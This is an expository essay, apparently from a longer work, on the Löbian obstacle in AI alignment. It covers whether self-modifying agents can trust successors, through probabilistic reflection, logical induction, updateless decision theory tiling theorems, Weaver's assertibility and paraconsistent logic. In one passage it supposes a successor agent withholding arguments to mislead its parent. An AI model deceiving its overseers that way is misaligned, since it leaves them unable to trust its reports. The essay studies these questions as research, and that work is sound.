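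Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a crossing of this sort in spaces with any number of dimensions, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. No program could calculate the probabilities, even roughly. The system gives probability 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes. A program that could calculate these probabilities to the nearest tenth could therefore answer "yes" for every theorem of PA, "no" for every sentence PA refutes, and either "yes" or "no" for every other sentence. Logicians have proved that no program can do this.

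Yudkowsky wrote that the result did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. Resolving it would also require a version of the theory that a computer could use and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

### Where Löb's proof breaks down

Later in 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Demski and colleagues recount. The thirteen-line proof fails if we replace "φ is provable" with "my probability for φ is at least 90 percent". The proof uses internal necessitation, the rule that whatever is provable is provably provable. The matching rule for beliefs would be that if my probability for φ is at least 90 percent, I am certain that it is. But if the probability is exactly 90 percent, the reflection principle makes me certain only that it is above 89.9 percent, above 89.99 percent, and so on.

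This small loss stops the proof. The self-referential sentence L now means "if my probability for L is at least 90 percent, then φ". The first part of the argument shows that φ follows if the probability of L exceeds 90 percent by some margin. To conclude that L is true, the argument would have to show that φ follows even when the probability is exactly 90 percent, but it always needs some margin above that.

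Löb's theorem itself also fails for probabilistic beliefs, as the false sentence 3 × 5 = 12 shows. The system gives this sentence probability 0, so by the reflection principle it is certain that its probability is below 10 percent. It is also certain of the conditional "if my probability for 3 × 5 = 12 is at least 90 percent, then 3 × 5 = 12", because it knows that the "if" part is false. If the theorem held, the system would have to believe that 3 × 5 = 12. The same argument doesn't work for proofs, because a consistent theory can never prove that it won't prove 3 × 5 = 12.

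Some useful consequences of Löb's theorem disappear too. The two FairBots cooperate because the theorem turns "if this is provable, we both cooperate" into a proof that they both cooperate. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, a later forum post, notes that the theorem's failure seemed to rule out a probabilistic version of this cooperation. It then explores the Payor Lemma, a related result that gives a similar kind of cooperation without Löb's theorem.

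### Why the absence of an obstacle is not yet trust

Armstrong removed a reason to think that trust was impossible, but did not prove that any agent would approve its successor. To approve its successor A0, an agent A1 needs a general rule linking A0's beliefs to the facts. A natural rule is that if A0 gives a statement φ a probability of at least p, then φ is true with probability at least p.

This can fail even when A0 and A1 have the same beliefs. Given that the system's probability for W is at least 30 percent, W is certainly false, so the system cannot accept the link for W with p = 0.3. This failure does not depend on Löb's theorem.

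An agent can also make poor decisions without violating the reflection principle. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described a choice between a safe $5 and a gamble that pays $10 unless a sentence G is true. G states that the agent assigns G a probability below 10 percent, so by the same reasoning as for W, its probability is exactly 10 percent. The gamble's expected payoff is therefore $9, so the agent should take it.

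But suppose the agent evaluates each option by imagining that it has chosen that option, and is already sure that it will take the $5. Taking the gamble then has probability 0, and the reflection principle barely constrains what the agent believes would happen if it did. It can believe that if it took the gamble, G would probably be true and the gamble would be worth less than $5. It takes the $5, as it expected, so none of its beliefs turn out wrong. Another commenter had run into similar problems and tentatively concluded that the principle is too weak for agents that decide this way.

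### Putting things off with probability 1

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports that Christiano's logic also fails the procrastination paradox, in which every agent in an endless series leaves a button for a later one to press. The post proves this for reflective oracles, a simpler relative of the logic. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult it.

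Each agent must press the button if the oracle gives less than a 100 percent chance that a later agent will. Otherwise it may do as it likes. Suppose the oracle gave only a 90 percent chance that agent 5 or a later agent would press. The chance that agent 6 or a later agent would press could not be higher, so agent 5 would have to press. But then the oracle should have given 100 percent instead of 90, which is a contradiction. The oracle must therefore give 100 percent at every point in the series, which leaves every agent free to wait. Its answers remain consistent with one another even if nobody ever presses the button.

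A sound theory rules out this kind of delay, but reflection guarantees only that the oracle's answers are consistent, not that they are true about an endless future.

Commenters disagreed about how much this matters. One pointed out that the problem disappears if the series has to end, and another found it hard to worry about infinite situations that seem unlikely to occur. According to the post, Fallenstein suggested considering only goals for which sufficiently late actions make little difference. Discounting later rewards solved the same problem for agents that rely on proofs.

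### A bet that loses its value

Delegation is also harder with probabilities because, unlike proof, they are not monotonic, so new evidence can overturn a correct judgement.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrated this in their 2013 paper with a bet that pays $50 if a fair coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails, and an agent that accepts any bet worth at least $20. Before the toss, the bet is worth 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $10 = $30 (the paper prints $25), so the agent should accept. If it then learns that the coin landed tails, the bet is worth $10 and the agent should refuse, even though its first judgement was correct.

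A parent therefore cannot simply add its successor's conclusion to its own knowledge, as it could with a theorem from a sound theory. If the parent A1 has seen the coin land tails and its successor A0 has not, A0 will correctly calculate that the bet is worth $30 given what it knows, but A1 should ignore that result.

When the successor knows more, the parent should defer to it. Suppose refusing the bet leaves the agent with $20, and A0 will see the coin before it decides. A0 will accept if the coin landed heads and refuse if it landed tails, so A1 can expect 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $20 = $35 from leaving the decision to A0, compared with $30 from accepting the bet in advance. But A1 can justify deferring only if it believes that A0 has all of A1's relevant evidence and uses it well. A1 now needs to establish this about A0 instead of establishing that a theory is sound.

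### How logical induction learns to trust itself

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. One argument for its laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who knew every theorem could always win money from a reasoner that hadn't had time to work them out.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) sets a standard for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. It treats a system's probability for a sentence on a given day as the price of a contract that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The traders in this market are programs with limited computing time. The system is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this standard, but it is far too slow for practical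 use.

A logical inductor also comes to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly, if its prices today kept disagreeing with what it expected its prices to be later, a trader could profit from the difference. The self-trust theorem makes this precise. Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability on day n, let Eₙ be the value the system expects on day n, and let f(n) be some later day. For a suitable sequence of sentences φₙ and probabilities pₙ:

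Eₙ[truth of φₙ × w] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[w]

The truth of φₙ counts as 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The weight w depends on how far the later probability of φₙ exceeds pₙ. The symbol ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero as n grows". The inequality means that if the system assumes it will later give φₙ a probability above pₙ, it already gives φₙ a probability of at least about pₙ.

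The theorem needs the weight because of sentences like W. If it used a sharp cut-off at, say, 70 percent, a sentence asserting that its own later probability will be at most 70 percent would refute it. So the weight rises gradually. It might be 0 up to 70 percent, one half at 75 percent and 1 from 80 percent up. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as giving the system limited-precision access to its later beliefs, and calls the sharp cut-off version false and undesirable.

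For example, suppose the system thinks its later probability for φ is equally likely to be 60, 75 or 90 percent, and expects φ to be true that often in each case. With the weights above, the left side is (0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.9)/3 = 0.425. The right side is 0.7 × (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.35, so the inequality holds.

This is a positive result about self-trust that needs no proof of soundness. Unlike Christiano's existence theorem, it applies to a system that a program can run. But the guarantee covers the long run and doesn't limit the error on any particular day. It also concerns the beliefs of one system that keeps running, whereas a parent needs to judge the decisions of a successor, which may have a different design.

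### Why it has been hard to turn into approval

LessWrong's *tiling agents* entry lists a June 2018 post, *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard*, and a preliminary attempt at probabilistic tiling two months later. Demski and colleagues were still looking for a satisfactory theorem in 2025. They explain what goes wrong for the kind of agent they favour.

That agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. It chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a perfect predictor that tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses you $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation refuses. Such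 an agent would want to rewire itself before the toss, so its design does not tile. A UDT agent pays and therefore has no need to rewire itself.

UDT relies on the agent's initial beliefs, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has done almost no computation yet. An agent that kept the commitments it would have made at the start might therefore be acting on nonsensical beliefs.

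Another problem is the length of a full description of the agent's beliefs. The agent has to consider the states of belief it might reach. But on any given day, a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences. A sentence describing its complete state of belief would have to list all those probabilities, which makes it much longer than any of those sentences, so the inductor has not assigned a probability to it.

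Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for these very long sentences. One requires today's probability to equal the weighted average of tomorrow's possible probabilities. If the system gives φ 60 percent today and will give it either 90 or 40 percent tomorrow, it must assign a 40 percent chance to the increase, since 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60. But a system can also obey this rule by being certain that its probabilities will never change, which is useless for an agent that needs to learn. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal needs further rules, and only conjecture that some combination will produce a tiling theorem.

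### Agents with no wish to rewrite themselves

Demski and colleagues prove tiling theorems for agents that maximize expected utility by assuming away most of these limits on what an agent knows about itself, though they describe the proofs as mathematical sketches. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times.

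Their simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, a version that chooses its responses to all possible observations in one calculation. They assume that only the agent's outward behaviour affects its reward. Any plan that includes self-modification then has the same value as a plan that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But because the calculation fixes every response at the start, there is no later reasoner for the agent to trust, and the theorem does not satisfy the Vingean principle in any interesting way.

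UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so it has to reason about choices it hasn't made yet and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red too and gets only $5, so it would have a reason to rewire itself.

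One theorem excludes these traps directly, by assuming that whenever a plan is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in it also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. Demski and colleagues reject this as an explanation of trust, because it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They then replace it with more detailed assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning |
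|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each self-modification fixes the response to one other observation and cannot force a further self-modification. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Rewiring itself to give a response is worth exactly as much as pretending to do so and then giving that response anyway. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | Leaving the other response to a calculation of the best pair of actions is worth at least as much as the best pair the agent could specify now. |
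| Action Coordination | The other response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will take whichever action its rule ranks highest, though it need not know which action that is. |

Suppose a delivery robot will choose between two roads tomorrow, and it expects 6 points from the north road and 8 from the south. Today it could rewire itself to take the south road. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth the same 8 points as pretending to rewire itself and then taking the south road anyway. By Faith in Joint Argmax, leaving the choice to a calculation of the best option is worth at least 8 points. Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure ensure that the robot will carry out this calculation tomorrow. Leaving itself alone is therefore worth at least as much to the robot as rewiring.

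The theorem relies mostly on the assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. A robot with an imperfect understanding of its own reasoning might suspect that there is a 25 percent chance it will choose the north road tomorrow. Leaving itself alone would then be worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.5 points, and it would prefer to rewire itself. A theorem about trust should address this kind of distrust, but the assumption rules it out from the start.

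Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The robot doesn't have to predict which road it will take, but it must already expect the choice to be as good as if it had worked out the answer. The theorem therefore identifies beliefs that are enough for an agent to trust itself, without involving Löb's theorem, but it doesn't show that a realistic agent could have good reasons for those beliefs. The assumptions also require the agent to form expectations about its own expectations, and the best-known consistent framework for this is Christiano's, which no program can implement.

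### Allowing a margin of error

*Tiling Without Omniscience: Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up paper, weakens the critical assumption by letting the agent expect its later choice to fall short of the best by some amount ε. The paper proves that no self-modification then looks better than leaving the agent alone by more than ε. The original proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, and the steps after it are exact equalities, so the error does not grow. For the robot, ε is 0.5 points, and rewiring looks better by exactly that much.

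A small ε is still an assumption, so the paper also analyses whether an agent could reduce the error by learning. The agent faces the same kind of decision repeatedly, estimates the value of each pair of actions, and tests its estimates against the rewards it receives. If it tracks those rewards well enough, its average error tends towards zero. The steps that rely on Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure add further errors, but under additional conditions their averages also tend towards zero.

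An agent's average loss can approach zero even if it never stops making errors. If it loses 1 point in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it has lost 100 points after 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.01, and the average keeps falling as the losses continue. That is good enough for a robot that chooses a road every morning, but it gives little reassurance about an agent that might make an irreversible change in one of the bad rounds. Relatedly, Demski and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn how good a permanent change is, because it never observes all the consequences.

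The follow-up still assumes, among other things about the structure of the problem, that the probabilities of the agent's responses to different observations are independent of each other. It proposes two ways to drop this assumption. The agent can accept a result that may not be the best possible, which replaces independence with a condition the agent can check for itself. Or it can commit to exploring its options, which lets it learn their values directly. Exploration suits repeated, reversible decisions much better than the choice to hand over control to an unfamiliar successor.

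### Estimates that later arguments can overturn

Logical inductors learn from long experience, but people often judge a mathematical claim by an argument that falls short of proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to make such arguments precise. They define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and estimates the probability that the statement is true.

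The main example is the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Near 10,000, about 1 number in 9.2 is prime. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both should be true for about 1 number in 85. The same reasoning applied to larger numbers predicts infinitely many such pairs.

It also implies that there are infinitely many prime pairs x and x + 1, which is false because one of the two numbers is always even. A good estimator should accept the original argument by default and abandon its conclusion when someone points this out. It should therefore handle the kind of revision that makes the coin bet difficult.

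A parent with such an estimator might treat its successor's estimate as one more argument. It could then rely on that estimate without proving the successor's reasoning sound, unless it found a specific reason not to. Christiano and colleagues suggest in an appendix that Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent an estimator from trusting its own estimates.

But they knew of no estimator with all the properties they wanted, such as treating quantities as independent by default, respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments. Simple rules can fail badly. Suppose an estimator guesses the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity. If A and B are each 0 or 1 but hard to calculate, it gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of one half. Exactly one combination must occur, so the four probabilities should add to 1, but they add to 2.

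Christiano and colleagues also expect that a valid argument will sometimes make even a good estimator less accurate. An estimator given only the argument for prime pairs of the form x and x + 1 would assign high probability to a false claim until it was also given the argument that one of the two numbers is always even. A successor could exploit this by withholding arguments from its parent, as the suggester withheld a failed bridge test.

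## Is a proof of soundness the right test of trust?

People rely on their own reasoning without proving it sound. A consistent agent that must prove its successor's reasoning sound cannot approve even an exact copy of itself, so this may be the wrong test. Several replies to the Löbian obstacle work within Löb's theorem by changing what an agent must establish before it acts or hands over control.

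### When every case is provable but the general statement is not

In *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2014), Weaver explains that the difficulties of proof-based agents are paradoxes only in the sense that they are highly counterintuitive, and none is a contradiction. In one difficulty discussed earlier, a machine may prove that its theory T can prove a safety condition A(n) for each number n, yet be unable to prove the general statement that A(n) holds for every n. If the machine may open a valve only after proving the general statement, it can't open the valve.

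In their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a theory T could avoid this gap. To do so, T would have to prove "for every n, A(n)" whenever it proves "for every n, T proves A(n)". Later that year, Weaver showed that no consistent theory can always do this if it contains PA and a program can list its axioms.

For the proof, let A(n) mean "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can reason about any n as follows:

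- If n does not code such a proof, a finite calculation confirms this, so T proves A(n).
- If n does code such a proof, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n).

T therefore proves "for every n, T proves A(n)". If T could always drop "T proves" from such a statement, it would prove "for every n, A(n)", which is Con(T). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T would then be inconsistent.

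A consistent theory of this kind can therefore take the step only in some cases or under some condition. For example, the theory Tκ proves that *if κ is above 0*, no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in Tκ. This statement covers all numbers, but it depends on a condition that Tκ can never prove.

Letting the machine act whenever it proves that A is provable would not close the gap, because it might prove only "either A is true or T proves A". Both possibilities seem to justify the action, but the machine may be unable to prove either one. Deleting every mention of provability is worse. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1", which is Gödel's theorem. Removing "PA proves" from both halves leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which amounts to saying that PA is inconsistent.

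### Assertible instead of true

Weaver's solution is to let the machine act on sentences that are "assertible", meaning that they have a perfect rational justification. This justification doesn't have to be a proof in any particular theory. Weaver adds a symbol for "assertible" to the theory, with rules that include these:

- If A holds, A is assertible.
- If A and "if A, then B" are both assertible, so is B.
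- A general statement is assertible exactly when all its instances are.

Weaver includes no rule for inferring A from "A is assertible." Adopting such a rule would mean trusting every justification, including those that used the rule itself. Weaver also does not make the usual assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

The sentence "This sentence is not assertible" shows why it matters that the agent lacks a rule for going from "assertible" to "true". If the sentence holds, it is not assertible. But anything that holds is assertible, so the sentence must be false. With the missing rule, the agent could then reason that if the sentence were assertible, it would be true, and since it is false, it is not assertible. But that is what the sentence says, so the agent would have contradicted itself. Without that rule, the agent can conclude only that if the sentence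 were assertible, a contradiction would be assertible too.

The enlarged theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. One added axiom states that the other axioms are assertible, and the added axiom is itself assertible because anything that holds is assertible. The rules of proof preserve assertibility, so every line of every proof is assertible. Tarski's theorem blocks the same argument for truth. Löb's theorem doesn't block the argument for assertibility, because the theory proves "if A is provable, A is assertible" but cannot infer A from "A is assertible".

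Weaver then lets a machine act on a proof that A is assertible whenever a proof of A would permit the same action. A machine whose theorem-proving assistant has proved A can now act without checking the proof. If every instance of a safety condition is provable, every instance is assertible, so the general statement is assertible and the machine can open the valve. If A is either true or provable, it is assertible.

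Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the enlarged theory never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency alone does not guarantee this. For example, PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, but it proves that a proof of 0 = 1 exists. Once enlarged, it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and therefore that every sentence is. A machine that used the enlarged theory could write 3 and 5 in the two registers and lose $1000. Under the old rule, the machine would need an actual proof that 3 × 5 = 12, which no consistent theory containing PA can supply.

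Weaver's rule removes the obstacle for a machine with an assistant, but it makes the choice of axioms more important. The machine now acts on the assumption that the theory is sound, so the designers have to trust the theory.

### When the successor acts

The step from "assertible" to "true" is also missing when the successor, A0, acts for itself. Suppose A0 acts only if it has proved that its action will achieve the goal. Its parent, A1, can infer that the claim "this action will achieve the goal" is assertible, but not that it is true.

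The designers could let A1 build A0 when A1 can infer only that success is assertible. But if A0 has the same design, it may act on the same basis. A1 can then infer only that it is assertible that success is assertible. However many layers of assertibility the designers allow both agents, A1's conclusion will have one more than the limit.

Weaver gets around this by letting each agent use one more layer than its successor, while the theory leaves the actual numbers unspecified. The first agent may use κ₁ layers, the second κ₂ and so on without end, where κₙ = κₙ₊₁ + 1 for every n. The extra layer lets each agent approve its successor, and all the agents share one theory. No whole numbers satisfy all these equations, but they introduce no contradiction because a single proof uses only finitely many of them, as with the axioms κ > 1, κ > 2 and so on.

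Weaver acknowledges that this construction is nonstandard and doubts that a standard one exists for the problem as posed. The construction moves the obstacle, because no agent in the chain proves that its successor will achieve the goal. Each agent proves only that success is assertible through an unspecified number of layers, and the designers have to decide that this is a good enough reason to act.

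Weaver's simpler option is to let the successor prove theorems but forbid it to act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean preventing it from rewriting certain parts of its code.

### "If my reasoning is reliable, so is my successor's"

Another reply is that a parent needs only conditional trust. A1 cannot prove that A0's reasoning is reliable, but it may be able to prove that A0's reasoning is reliable if A1's is. When both use T, A1 mostly needs to prove that A0's proof checker works. Many bad successors would still fail this test, such as one whose checker accepts proofs with missing steps.

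Conditional trust is a good reason to build A0 if A1 would otherwise keep acting on proofs in T. Suppose A1 runs a power station and will keep running it on those proofs unless it hands over to A0. Refusing to build A0 then doesn't protect against a false axiom in T. But in the register puzzle, A1 can leave the registers alone and get $0 whether or not T is sound. To do better, it needs to know that A0 will write a correct pair, and a proof that A0 is as reliable as A1 does not establish this.

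A parent and its successor can also share a flaw that only the successor is powerful enough to expose. Suppose T contains a contradiction whose shortest proof has a billion symbols. The parent, A1, considers only proofs of up to a million symbols and has never made a mistake. Its faster successor, A0, considers proofs of up to a trillion symbols, so it could find the contradiction and use it to justify any action. The conditional "if T is sound, A0 reasons soundly" would still be true, but no one could have foreseen the problem from A1's record.

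A1 also needs a new rule to act on conditional trust. Let R be the statement "whenever T proves that an action achieves the goal, the action does achieve it". The new rule lets an agent take an action if T proves "if R, then this action achieves the goal". A1 can now approve an A0 that follows the old rule. But the new rule is equivalent to acting on proofs in a stronger theory, T with R as an extra axiom, and R covers only proofs in T. A1 therefore cannot approve a copy of itself that follows the new rule.

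The designers could try to replace R with a statement R* that the new rule is reliable: "any action that T proves will achieve the goal if R* is true will achieve it". The diagonal lemma supplies such a statement. But T with R* as an axiom then proves its own soundness for claims that an action will achieve the goal. By Löb's theorem, it proves that every action will achieve the goal, so the rule permits the agent to write 3 and 5.

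Conditional trust therefore moves the obstacle for an agent that must justify everything by proof. For people, it can be a good reason to approve a successor, but only if they already trust the parent.

### Trust as a belief outside the logic

The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that there is no obstacle to remove. It objects to defining trust as a formal proof that another agent's conclusions will be true. Under this definition, an agent cannot trust itself, even though any agent that acts on its own proofs already treats them as true.

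According to the post, logic alone could never justify an agent's belief that its logic is sound, because logic only manipulates symbols and the truth of a theorem depends on what its symbols refer to. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason without error and still be wrong about a real game. The post compares this to David Hume's problem of induction, which is that no purely logical argument can justify our inferences about what our actions will cause. An agent should therefore hold its belief in soundness outside the logic, test that belief against experience and revise it when it fails. The same belief lets it trust any other agent's proofs that are valid in that logic.

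A commenter objected that if A1's extra belief is that T is sound, the belief covers agents that use only T, but not agents that also rely on the belief, such as A1 itself. The post's author replied that the successor's other beliefs don't matter as long as it acts only on valid proofs in T. The commenter then asked what the agent would do differently, since the author had said the belief did not change its reasoning. A proof-based agent can already accept another agent's proof after seeing it. The difficulty is that, to delegate, A1 must rely on proofs that its successor has not yet found.

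The author maintained that the obstacle concerned only the successor's reasoning, and that getting a successor to act well on sound reasoning was a separate problem. The commenter later admitted to having been too stubborn about the definition of trust, and noted that the 2013 paper said only that the obstacle "naively" seems to arise.

The post makes a good case against treating soundness as purely formal. An agent that tests its axioms against experience may notice a false assumption about valves or chess that a proof from those axioms would never reveal. But the post assumes the trust that A1 lacks. That trust can have an effect only if it appears somewhere in A1's program as permission to build A0.

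### A separate test for successors

Designers could write that permission as a second rule. To take an ordinary action, an agent would still have to prove in T that the action achieves the goal. To build a successor, it would have to prove in T only that the successor follows these same two rules.

A1 can meet the second criterion by reading A0's code, because the criterion concerns what A0 must prove before acting, not the results. A0 can approve its own successor in the same way, and so on indefinitely. If T is sound, every successor follows the rules and every ordinary action that any of them takes achieves the goal, even though no agent has to prove that T is sound.

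Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) reject this split because of the naturalistic principle, which requires an agent to judge changes to its own code as it judges any other action. The split also requires a boundary between successors and other machines, which may be hard to draw. Suppose A1 writes a script that adjusts the gates of a dam whenever a remote server finds a suitable proof. If the script counts as a successor, A1 only has to prove that it follows the two rules. If it counts as a tool, A1 has to prove that the adjustments will achieve the goal, and the Löbian obstacle returns. A1's decision would depend on how its designers had classified the script, even though the script would affect the water in the same way.

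The test for successors also doesn't measure how useful they are. An A0 that never does anything passes, while one that uses a stronger, sound theory fails because it would act on proofs that are not valid in T. The designers could add a preference for faster successors, but they would still have to settle the axioms at the start.

These are practical drawbacks, and designers willing to keep the approval rule fixed may accept them. The split criterion lets an agent delegate to its equals indefinitely by assuming that T is sound. The designers believe this, and the rule they give the agent is safe only if they are right.

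### Beliefs that escape Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem applies to beliefs as well as proofs if the agent can form self-referential sentences and its beliefs obey the three rules that Löb used for provability. One of these rules, internal necessitation, becomes the introspection rule for beliefs: if an agent believes A, it believes that it believes A. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Seth Ahrenbach drops this rule. He also rejects the assumption that agents believe all their beliefs to be knowledge, because it would bring the rule back. An agent that believed A would believe that it knew A, and since knowing implies believing, it would believe that it believed A. Ahrenbach replaces this assumption with a more modest one, that an agent that believes A does not also believe that it doesn't know A.

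Löb's theorem no longer follows for belief, so an agent can believe "if I believe the bridge is safe, then it is safe" without having to believe that the bridge is safe.

But Ahrenbach's logic keeps two rules about knowledge that cause trouble even without the introspection rule. Anything the agent knows is true, and the agent knows every theorem of its logic. Consider the sentence "I do not know this sentence":

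1. If the agent knows the sentence, the sentence is true, so the agent does not know it. This is a contradiction, so the agent does not know it.
2. That is exactly what the sentence means, so the logic has just proved the sentence.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows the sentence, which contradicts step 1.

David Kaplan and Richard Montague described this paradox in 1960. It makes Ahrenbach's logic inconsistent for agents that can form such sentences, which are the agents the logic is meant to describe.

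The rules for belief avoid this argument because beliefs can be false, but they still don't allow the general trust that A1 needs. Suppose we add the axiom that, for every sentence A, the agent believes "if I believe A, then A". Apply this to the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". The agent believes that if it believed the sentence, the sentence would be true, and so it would not believe it. It therefore believes that it does not believe the sentence. That is what the sentence says, so the agent believes the sentence. We have now proved that it believes the sentence, and the agent believes every theorem, so it also believes that it believes the sentence. This contradicts its belief that it does not, and Ahrenbach's logic forbids contradictory beliefs.

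Dropping the introspection rule therefore removes Löb's theorem for belief but not the obstacle. Designers also can't drop the rule for a machine that acts on proofs in PA, because provability in PA obeys all three of Löb's rules, whatever logic the designers use to describe the machine's beliefs.

### Allowing contradictions

A more radical proposal is to change the logic so that a contradiction no longer implies every sentence. In such a paraconsistent logic, a theory can contain its own soundness schema without proving every sentence. One such logic, LP, allows some sentences to be both true and false.

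This interferes with modus ponens, the rule that leads from A and "if A, then B" to B. In LP, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false or B is true. Suppose A is both true and false, and B is only false. Then A and "if A, then B" both count as true, but B does not. So an agent that uses LP can have the axiom "if T proves that 2 and 6 are correct, then they are", and know that T proves they are correct, without being entitled to conclude that they are.

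Designers can add a different kind of "if" that allows this inference, but they must then give up the rule that shortens "if A, then if A, then B" to "if A, then B". Otherwise, the sentence "If this sentence is true, then 3 × 5 = 12" leads to a proof that 3 × 5 = 12. This is Curry's paradox, and its sentence closely resembles the L in the proof of Löb's theorem.

The philosopher Graham Priest, who defends paraconsistent logic, argues that a paraconsistent theory can keep all the truths of ordinary arithmetic. A letter to the editors of Inference objects that his argument depends on mathematical induction and modus ponens, so it would be invalid by his own standards if he gave up modus ponens. Priest could answer that mathematicians who use ordinary logic should still accept the argument. But designers who accepted it for that reason would be relying on ordinary logic for their confidence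 in the agent.

Even if a paraconsistent theory keeps every truth of arithmetic, it may also prove falsehoods. An agent using it could prove both that an action achieves its goal and that it doesn't. Its designers could also require a proof that no proof of failure exists, but the theory might prove that too, while also proving that the action fails. Changing the logic removes the contradiction that Löb's theorem would otherwise cause, but a proof of success no longer rules out failure.
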